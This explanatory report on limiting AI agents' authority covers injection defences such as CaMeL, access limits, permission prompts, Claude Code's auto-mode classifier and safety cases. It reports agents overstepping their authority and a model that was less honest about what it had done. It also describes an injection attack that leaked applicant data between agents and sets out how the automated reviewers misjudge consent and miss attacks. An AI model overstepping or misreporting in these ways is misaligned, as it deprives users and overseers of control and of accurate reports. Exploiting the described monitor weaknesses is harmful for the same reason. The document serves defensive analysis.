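*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that hostile text could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its own rules. The version Shi and colleagues released in May prevents this from happening silently, but an operator can still set it to approve everything.

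### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the material the agent collects, and it writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads that untrusted material and extracts what the program needs. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and can check this record before every tool call.

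For the accounts assistant, the program might read an invoice, extract the supplier and amount, find the matching order, and draft a payment if the invoice and order agree. A planted instruction to edit the repository would have no effect, because the program contains no such step. A forger could still put a false amount or bank account number in the invoice, so the firm would also need a rule on data, such as accepting bank details only from the supplier register.

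Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how much CaMeL reduced task completion, using five models on 112 workplace tasks in which one agent coordinates four specialised agents. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Additional rules on data, which they did not use, could have blocked more tasks.

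The researchers also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent treated it as data, but the coordinator included it in its message to the notification agent. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules, the notification agent took the message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

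The multi-CaMeL defense sends instructions and data between agents separately, and only the instructions reach the receiving agent's planning model. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

Most of that 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without any added protection, the rate was 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, CaMeL offers little to an operator of the newest models and noticeably reduces the share of tasks completed. But the benchmark uses fixed attacks, while real attackers adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large trial in which adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded against every leading model tested. The case for CaMeL therefore depends more on its guarantee than on these scores.

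Two other papers from 2026 extend CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify rules before a plan runs, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

### What the protection costs

The results for the three designs come from different tests, so the rows below do not rank them.

| Design and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Cost |
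|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change in completed tasks |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change in completed tasks |
| CaMeL in each agent, multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed, on the workplace test |
| Multi-CaMeL, multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer, on the workplace test |
| Jing's four roles with a sandbox | 98.3% | 7.7% | 11.1% of harmless tasks denied |

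*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo under defences that track the source of data, including CaMeL. The researchers consider the usual comparison with unprotected agents unfair, because it requires the protected agent to finish without help while assuming that a person would approve anything the unprotected agent tries to do. A firm worried about attacks would have to check many of those actions.

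Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules it works under into account when it plans. If an email lists ten jobs, for example, the agent can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. Compared with an earlier design, it completed up to 9% more tasks without human help and reduced how often it needed a person by a factor of up to 1.9.

Strict rules can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a benchmark where simple checks raised task success by blocking actions that would have damaged records beyond repair.

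### Objections to fixed limits

Operators often don't know in advance what access a task needs. This matters little for invoice processing, which follows the same steps every time, but an agent looking for the cause of a software fault can't list the files it will need. Progent and the borrowing scheme both let an agent ask for more access, but whoever approves the request must then decide what the task needs. Silverlock would keep the limits fixed during a task and use the logs to revise the template for later tasks. He cautions that repeated refusals don't prove a template is too narrow, since an attacker could cause them on purpose. For open-ended work, an operator will probably have to choose between broad access in an isolated environment and frequent interruptions.

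People are also tempted to remove tight limits. At the rate Jing measured, a firm with 200 harmless tasks would have about 22 refused. Microsoft describes teams that grant an administrator role to get a trial working and never replace it. Better designs reduce the annoyance, but it also helps if the person who can lift a limit isn't the one it inconveniences. If the clerk needs the finance manager's agreement to raise a payment cap, the clerk is less likely to remove the cap altogether on a busy afternoon.

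Finally, access rules can't express everything a person meant. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to favour one legitimate product over another, because each choice lies within the access the task requires. The accounts assistant could also follow every rule and still draft a payment for goods that arrived broken. Some unstated wishes, such as not deleting email, can be enforced once someone writes them down. Others depend on judgement, so the firm needs someone to review the action itself. A rule can still limit the damage, because a $2,000 cap applies to foolish payments as well as fraudulent ones.

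All of these limits work only if the agent has no way around them. Parkinson and colleagues call this the most demanding assumption in their proposal, since a password accidentally left in a tool would break it. The software that enforces a limit can also contain flaws, as Jing's did, and a more capable agent may be better at finding them.

### The accounts assistant under these limits

The firm could rewrite the assistant's configuration like this:

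| Part | New setting |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account in each system, with the finance manager as owner |
| Permissions | Read one invoice and the matching order; read the contract if the invoice mentions one; draft one payment to the account in the supplier register |
| Credential | Issued by the office server for each invoice; expires after ten minutes |
| Delegation | A copy gets part of the assistant's access and shares its caps |
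| Separation of duties | The clerk confirms payments through the bank; the finance manager changes the supplier register, after the clerk has telephoned the supplier; an employee reviews and deploys changes to scripts |
| Isolation | Connections only to the systems the invoice requires; no other internet access |
| Caps | $2,000 in payments and 40 drafts a day; two copies |

The settings are stored outside the repository, and the deployment service no longer runs as administrator. The assistant can still suggest a repair to the import script, but the suggestion goes to an employee as text.

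Under the old configuration, the assistant's three abilities grew to eight because the deployment service ran every change the assistant made. With an employee between the assistant and the service, none of the rules that produced the other five abilities applies automatically. The assistant could still persuade the employee to deploy something harmful, and the clerk could still confirm a payment without reading it, although at 40 drafts a day she has time to check them.

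The main drawback of these limits for the firm is delay. If the import script fails on a Saturday, invoices wait until Monday. A bill for $2,500 exceeds the cap, so the clerk has to enter it herself. If many bills are that large, the finance manager should set a higher cap that fits the firm's business, or her staff will soon ask her to remove the cap.

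## Checking actions one at a time: human approval and automated review

Access limits that let an agent draft a sensible payment also let it draft one for goods that arrived broken, so the action itself needs review. Many agents use permission prompts, which stop the agent before an action, show the user what it is about to do, and wait for a yes or no. In automated review, a second AI model decides instead.

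### Why people stop reading prompts

A permission prompt lets the user, who knows what she wanted, refuse an action before the AI system takes it. It protects her only if she reads it, understands it and is willing to say no. Almost every request is harmless, so approving without looking rarely causes harm, while each refusal delays her own work. This leads to a habit of approving requests without reading them, known as approval fatigue.

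The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's single-action prompts doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because attentive users would approve just as many if 97% of the requests deserved it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of request. Comparing the two rates probably exaggerates the difference in attention, since a plan gives users much more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, without having looked for danger.

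Even a user who reads every prompt may not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A prompt typically shows a command but not its effect on the user's files, so running a script looks routine whatever the script contains.

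*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Suppose the accounts assistant asks to email a summary to a supplier. To judge whether that is safe, the clerk would have to know which contracts the assistant read an hour earlier.

Being careful with code doesn't reliably make developers careful about approving actions, either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The survey doesn't show why, but perhaps the heaviest users both hear about more incidents and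 face more approval prompts.

### What reviewers catch

Anthropic's main evidence against manual approval is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which a research vendor ran. The testers did coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the response. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.) Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated review, on the same commands:

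| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so human review of this kind adds almost nothing to the automated check.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation.

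Part of the explanation may be that the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone whose own database was at risk would probably look harder. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful or keener to finish. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

People did much better in a smaller study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Each participant used one of three designs:

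| Design | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approves every action | 59.6% | 18 |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the participant | 53.9% | 10 |
| The participant sets standing rules: allow, ask or never | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Attention was probably easier to sustain in this study because there were at most 18 prompts, each described an action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal. The two studies also tested different things, because the overreach in this one was often mild and some participants may have welcomed it. Of the 34 participants asked about every action, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

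The model in the second design referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. An accurate automated filter therefore has limited use if it passes the hard cases to someone who tends to say yes. Standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design when asked, yet they still reported feeling highly in control.

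### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced auto mode as an optional preview. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system sorts an agent's actions:

- Actions that only read, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
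- Changes to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. This includes most commands, web requests, connections to outside services and the starting of other agents.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

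The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaving out the tool results keeps planted instructions away from it. But the classifier then can't check where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or guessed.

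The classifier has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust outside code or services without good reason, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in. Anthropic has since added a class of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

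When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer route or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, return the session to manual approval. If the agent is running where no user can respond, the process ends instead. This safeguard responds only to blocks, and nothing alerts anyone when the classifier wrongly allows an action.

### Seeing the danger and misjudging the consent

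Anthropic published these error rates for auto mode's original version:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial attempts to leak data missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some of the dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. For an agent that takes 500 actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would mean about two wrongful blocks a day, each usually requiring one retry.

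The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about nine of 52 cases, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to detect.

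In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), and the classifier treats this as consent to overwrite the project's history, which she never mentioned. It also sometimes treats her approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

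A reviewer that knows which commands are dangerous may still have to guess what the user authorized. If the finance manager tells the accounts assistant to "sort out" an angry supplier, a reviewer could know that submitting a payment moves money but not whether she meant to allow it. People also disagree about such cases, as the annotators did in *DelegationBench*. Asking her would settle the question, but frequent questions bring back the fatigue that automated review is supposed to avoid.

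### The change of default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting a week later. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. In a 22 October update, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

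Switching to auto mode can widen or narrow an agent's authority, depending on what the user did before. As a rough estimate from the tester study, auto mode would catch 89 of every 100 dangerous commands. A user who had bypassed all checks was catching none, and a user like the average tester was catching 14, so both would be better off. But a careful reviewer who used to catch 95 would be worse off, because the number of dangerous commands that get through would rise from five to 11.

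The new default is also less likely to reach the users whose agents it would restrain most. Users who had already chosen another setting were asked at most once whether to switch, so someone who had set an agent to bypass every check could keep it that way. Users who had never changed the setting, and had been getting prompts, moved to auto mode automatically. Many of them had standing rules broad enough to silence most prompts, and auto mode restrains their agents by suspending those rules. But for users who had no such rules and read each prompt, the vendor's change gave the agent more authority without any action on their part.

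Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode compare it with different kinds of reviewer. The earlier one says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a person who approves every action carefully. The August announcement says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review by the typical user on every measure. Both can be true, and a default has to suit typical users. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But users may not know whether they are careful or typical reviewers, since Yan's participants felt in control however much overreach they let through.

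With auto mode, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Longer runs may include more attempts at something dangerous. The testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before auto mode let more through than the testers did. Auto mode already does worse than the careful reviewer, and any increase in attempts would widen that gap.

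The change was probably an improvement for most Claude Code users. It is harder to defend for the minority who carefully reviewed each action before approving it, and a plain notice of what they were giving up would have taken little effort.

### How well the evidence holds up

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so those in auto mode may have been more skilled or had safer work.

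The rates also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced six sessions with serious harm, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions. The rates would be 6% and 2.4%, although the amount of harm was the same. Readers can't tell how much of the reported difference is real without knowing how many sessions took place in each mode and how many were flagged.

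Outside firms have tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research attacked it, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed. The share of all attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival coding agent with its own automated reviewer. But the latest Claude models resisted almost as well with no checks (0.09% of attacks succeeded), so this test shows little about what auto mode adds. Codex's reviewer made a bigger difference, since 19.03% of attacks on the same model succeeded without it. OpenAI has updated that reviewer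 since the test.

Independent researchers have found weaker protection. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions (115 of 142). Some of those were never sent to the classifier, but the classifier also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

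Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which ordinary work seldom does. They also tested an early version. Still, their result is what one would expect if the classifier's main weakness is judging consent. It suggests that operators who often give vague instructions should expect much less protection than the published rate implies.

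*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found harm in 14.8% of 682 coding tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model as the agent, so the study tests the design more than Anthropic's product.

They argue that automated reviewers miss harm because they judge a command by its text, and the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the project and shows a reviewing model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, with the same models, harm on the 682 tasks fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The researchers also built a second set of tasks, in which ordinary-looking commands did hidden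 damage, and there harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the copy, so Caper could test a repair to the import script but not a bank transfer.

The claim that auto mode outperforms people is based largely on the experiment with 1,053 testers, which none of this independent work repeats. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

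### Asking about fewer things

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. It lets the user judge a job as a whole, including combinations such as reading contracts and then emailing a supplier. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people take this decision more seriously, though nobody has planted dangerous steps in plans to see how many users would notice. A plan also covers only what the agent expected to do. If the agent hits an obstacle halfway through, something still has to check whether its next step falls within the plan. CaMeL's software does this by running only the steps written in advance. The agent can also pause for confirmation during the job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations partway through a task to a single one at the end.

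An operator could instead require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted the agent to check with them before acting. The average was 4.65 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. The lowest average was for checking which version of an assignment to submit. That task had the highest stakes, but the student could still verify the answer before acting on it. One student wanted a final check on the email despite having told the agent to send it.

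This is evidence about what people want, not about whether they would catch a bad email. The email was also the only task in which the agent did something irreversible that another person would see, so the study can't separate the effects of those two features. But rarer prompts should at least reduce fatigue. At the wholesale firm, the clerk might see 40 draft payments a day but only two changes of bank details a month, so she would have time to telephone the supplier about each change.

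Someone still has to decide which actions count as irreversible. Yan tested a model that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences, and it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Reading is hard to classify because it doesn't change any files, but an agent that has read a private message can't unread it. For a small, fixed set of tools like the accounts assistant's, the finance manager could list the irreversible actions by hand.

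Agents could also ask only when they are unsure. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, but they chose when to ask and often asked too late. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in from a user's past decisions. In its evaluation, a simulated user approved 95% of requests, so the agent inferred that she wanted fewer check-ins and stopped seeking approval for low-risk plans. Signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files, still triggered a check.

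By that standard, the average Claude Code user, who approves 97% of prompts, would also seem to want fewer questions. But Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. An accounts assistant that learned from the clerk's clicks might infer that she trusts it when she has in fact stopped reading. Before letting it ask less often, the firm could plant errors to check that she still reads the requests, as it could with the finance manager and the monthly reports.

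## How much evidence should come before an extension of authority

Suppose the clerk catches every planted error, so the firm knows she reads the requests. The accounts assistant has now drafted 1,000 payments in a row without a mistake, and the finance manager is deciding whether to let it submit payments on its own.

### What a clean record shows

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 runs aren't enough to show that.

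How much this should reassure the firm depends on the cost of a failure:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Cost of one failure | Upper bound on expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $1,000 | $3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $1 million | $3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | $1 million | $3 |

If a new permission raises the cost of a failure from $1,000 to $1 million, the assistant needs a million runs without a failure to bring the bound on expected loss back to $3. At 40 invoices a day and 250 working days a year, that would take 100 years. Even then, expected loss may be the wrong measure for a small firm that could not survive losing $1 million once.

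In general, keeping the expected loss below L dollars a run takes about 3C/L clean runs, where C is the cost of a failure. Reducing C is usually much quicker than lengthening the record. For example, the $2,000 daily cap and the clerk's Friday check limit C to $10,000, so the firm would need 10,000 clean runs, or one year's work.

### Why the bound is too generous

The calculation assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and a new permission can break that assumption. A record of drafting payments contains no trials of submitting one without asking, so the upper bound for that action is 100%. Tests of the same model elsewhere might justify a lower figure, but a longer record of drafting would not. A new memory or a larger compute budget could also change how often the assistant makes its old mistakes.

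The bound also covers only the failures that someone noticed. If the clerk caught mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands (13.6%), the bound after 1,000 apparently clean runs would be 2.2% instead of 0.3%.

Runs can also share a cause of failure, as they did in AuthorizationBench, where agents tended to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. Suppose the 1,000 invoices came from only 20 suppliers, and the assistant's mistakes depend mainly on each supplier's invoice layout. The firm then effectively has 20 trials for judging how the assistant will handle a new supplier, and the bound is about 14%.

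### Reversibility

An operator can justify an extension with less evidence if mistakes under it are easy to undo and the extension itself is easy to revoke. An extension that is easy to revoke can still allow mistakes that are hard to undo. The firm can close the assistant's access to the contract archive in seconds, but it can't recall a contract that the assistant has already sent to an outsider.

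Suppose a new permission would save the firm $500 a month if the assistant handles it well and cost $20,000 a month if it doesn't, and the finance manager puts the chance of the bad case at 5%. On average the firm would lose $525 a month, so a permanent grant would be a mistake. But if she can spot the problem and revoke the permission after one month, the firm risks the $20,000 only once, and its average cumulative savings exceed its losses by the third month. Granting the permission on these terms makes sense only if the damage becomes apparent within the month and the firm can survive it.

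Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, takes a similar position. Anthropic expects to give AI systems more autonomy step by step, as trust in their values and behaviour improves. It regards granting them irrevocable high-stakes power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible. The constitution doesn't specify how much evidence each step requires.

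An ordinary grant of authority can become hard to revoke once people rely on it, even though few operators would hand over irrevocable power in a single decision. A firm whose AI system makes its payments could guard against this by having a clerk make them all by hand one day a month.

### Questions before any record exists

Researchers and developers have proposed several ways of deciding on extensions. They differ in the evidence they require, who judges it, and how authority ends:

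| Proposal | Evidence | Who judges it | How authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's questions | An analysis of what each affordance and permission makes possible | The operator | A later review narrows or removes it |
| Limits from benchmark errors | A model's wrong answers on tests that resemble the real job | The operator | The operator blocks whatever would make those errors harmful |
| Autonomy certificates | A demonstration of how much the agent involves its user, plus private tests | A third party | The certificate lapses when the agent or its environment changes |
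| Evidence-dependent authorisation | Results that still apply to present conditions | Software, under rules and a ceiling that people set | Automatic reduction |
| Safety cases, in OpenAI's version | A structured argument about risk | The company's own leaders | A pause or a return to an earlier version |

Apollo's questions are the only ones an operator could answer before running the agent. Stix and colleagues want the operator to ask first whether the deployment context is high-stakes and whether a failure there could spread to connected systems. For each affordance, the operator asks whether the task needs it, then considers every action it could enable and uses permissions to block the harmful ones. For each permission, the operator grants the minimum and weighs the added usefulness against the loss of human oversight. Stix and colleagues also want operators to plan for future systems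 that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. An agent's request for wider access should therefore be treated as weak evidence that it needs that access.

These questions could have exposed the wholesale firm's repository problem if somebody had traced the consequences as far as the deployment service. But there is no set standard for which answers are good enough, and nobody can list every action open to an agent that can run code. The operator who wants the extension also answers the questions.

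*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes how defence and intelligence agencies can replace some of this guesswork with test results. The agency tests a model on questions close to its real work, then identifies which affordances and permissions would let the model cause harm by acting on each wrong answer. It restricts those but leaves the model able to carry out the correct action.

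The paper's example is derivative classification, which means deciding how secret a new document is when it reuses classified information. Suppose a model labels a secret summary as unclassified. The mistake does little damage if the model can only save the summary for a person to check, but it could cause a leak if the model can also email documents outside the agency. The agency would remove the email permission and keep the model's other permissions.

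This method takes little effort and focuses on mistakes the model actually makes. But it would place no limits on a model with a perfect score, even if the test left out the situation that matters or the model detected that it was being tested. The paper rightly presents the method as a complement to threat modelling and continuous monitoring.

### Levels and certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role that remains for the user:

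1. Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action.
5. Observer: the user can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

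Autonomy in this sense is separate from what an agent's tools allow. An agent with only a calculator could run at level 5 without much risk. The accounts assistant is at level 4 while the clerk confirms each payment, and it would stay there even if the firm gave it access to every contract in the archive.

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party such as AISI or METR certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The third party then runs its own private tests. Feng and colleagues suggest starting with no user involvement and adding more in each round until the agent's success rate reaches a set threshold. The least involvement needed to reach that threshold determines the agent's level.

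That test partly measures skill. A clumsy agent that never asks permission might fail alone but pass with help, and so get a lower level than a more competent agent. A low level also guarantees little when users approve requests without reading them. Feng and colleagues concede that a level 4 agent can be about as risky as a level 5 agent if the only difference between them is one simple approval.

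The most useful part of the proposal is probably its rule for when certificates expire. A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of them can invalidate it. The developer then has to submit new evidence, although the review may be quicker for minor changes. Giving the accounts assistant access to the contract archive would therefore require a new review, even though its level stayed the same. Feng and colleagues describe how to issue and renew certificates, but not how to revoke one after an incident. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

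### Authority that follows current evidence

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari proposes software that recalculates an agent's authority whenever something that justified it changes. A person sets a ceiling on that authority. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority depends on evidence that is both valid (genuine and still in date) and applicable (present conditions match the ones it assumes).

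Shajari's example is a trading agent tested under certain assumptions about market conditions. If prices begin to swing wildly, the test results no longer apply, even though they are genuine and the agent hasn't changed. The software might respond by lowering the agent's trading limits, requiring a person to approve each order, or letting the agent only recommend trades. When new evidence arrives, the software can restore the lost authority or extend it up to the ceiling, but only the person who set the ceiling can raise it. Shajari also points to a related scheme, Earned Authority, in which increases require evidence and reductions don't. That asymmetry makes sense wherever a mistaken reduction only causes some delay.

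Actions already under way need separate treatment. Suppose the agent queues an order under version 41 of its authority, and its limit is lowered before the order goes out. The software at the last step detects that version 42 is now in force and rejects the order, which then needs fresh authorisation. Similarly, if an agent that learns on the job has rewritten its own memory or instructions, its earlier authority does not automatically carry over under the scheme.

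The proposal corrects the main error in relying on a clean record by making the operator write down the conditions under which the record counts. Shajari tested it only with a trading agent and a simulated broker, so the results show that his software follows its own rules but don't show that it prevents harm. The software also can't respond to a change that nobody detects. Someone still has to decide how much evidence justifies how much authority, which again requires calculating how often failures would occur and how much damage they would do.

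### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can draw on a clean record, access limits, monitoring and tests of the model, and it has to explain how they fit together.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies the idea to training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. They call for reviews of the training data, attempts to break the containment using versions of the models being trained, and tamper-proof records of what agents did. Developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. A live monitor would automatically pause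 a run if it detected a serious problem.

The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Blocked attempts are probably much more common than successful ones, so they would show up in a shorter record.

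By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI does not have to convince anyone outside the company, except where the law requires it.

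That is a serious weakness, because the people who judge the argument also gain from accepting it. But they don't always accept it. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on two points in internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by thezvi, the model was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

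OpenAI has thought more than most about how to withdraw authority. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if no breach has been confirmed. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a control that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the servers that run the models, so it works even if a research team never wrote an off-switch.

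Restoring authority also requires evidence. After its long-running model misbehaved in July, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and changed the model's training before giving employees limited access again. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

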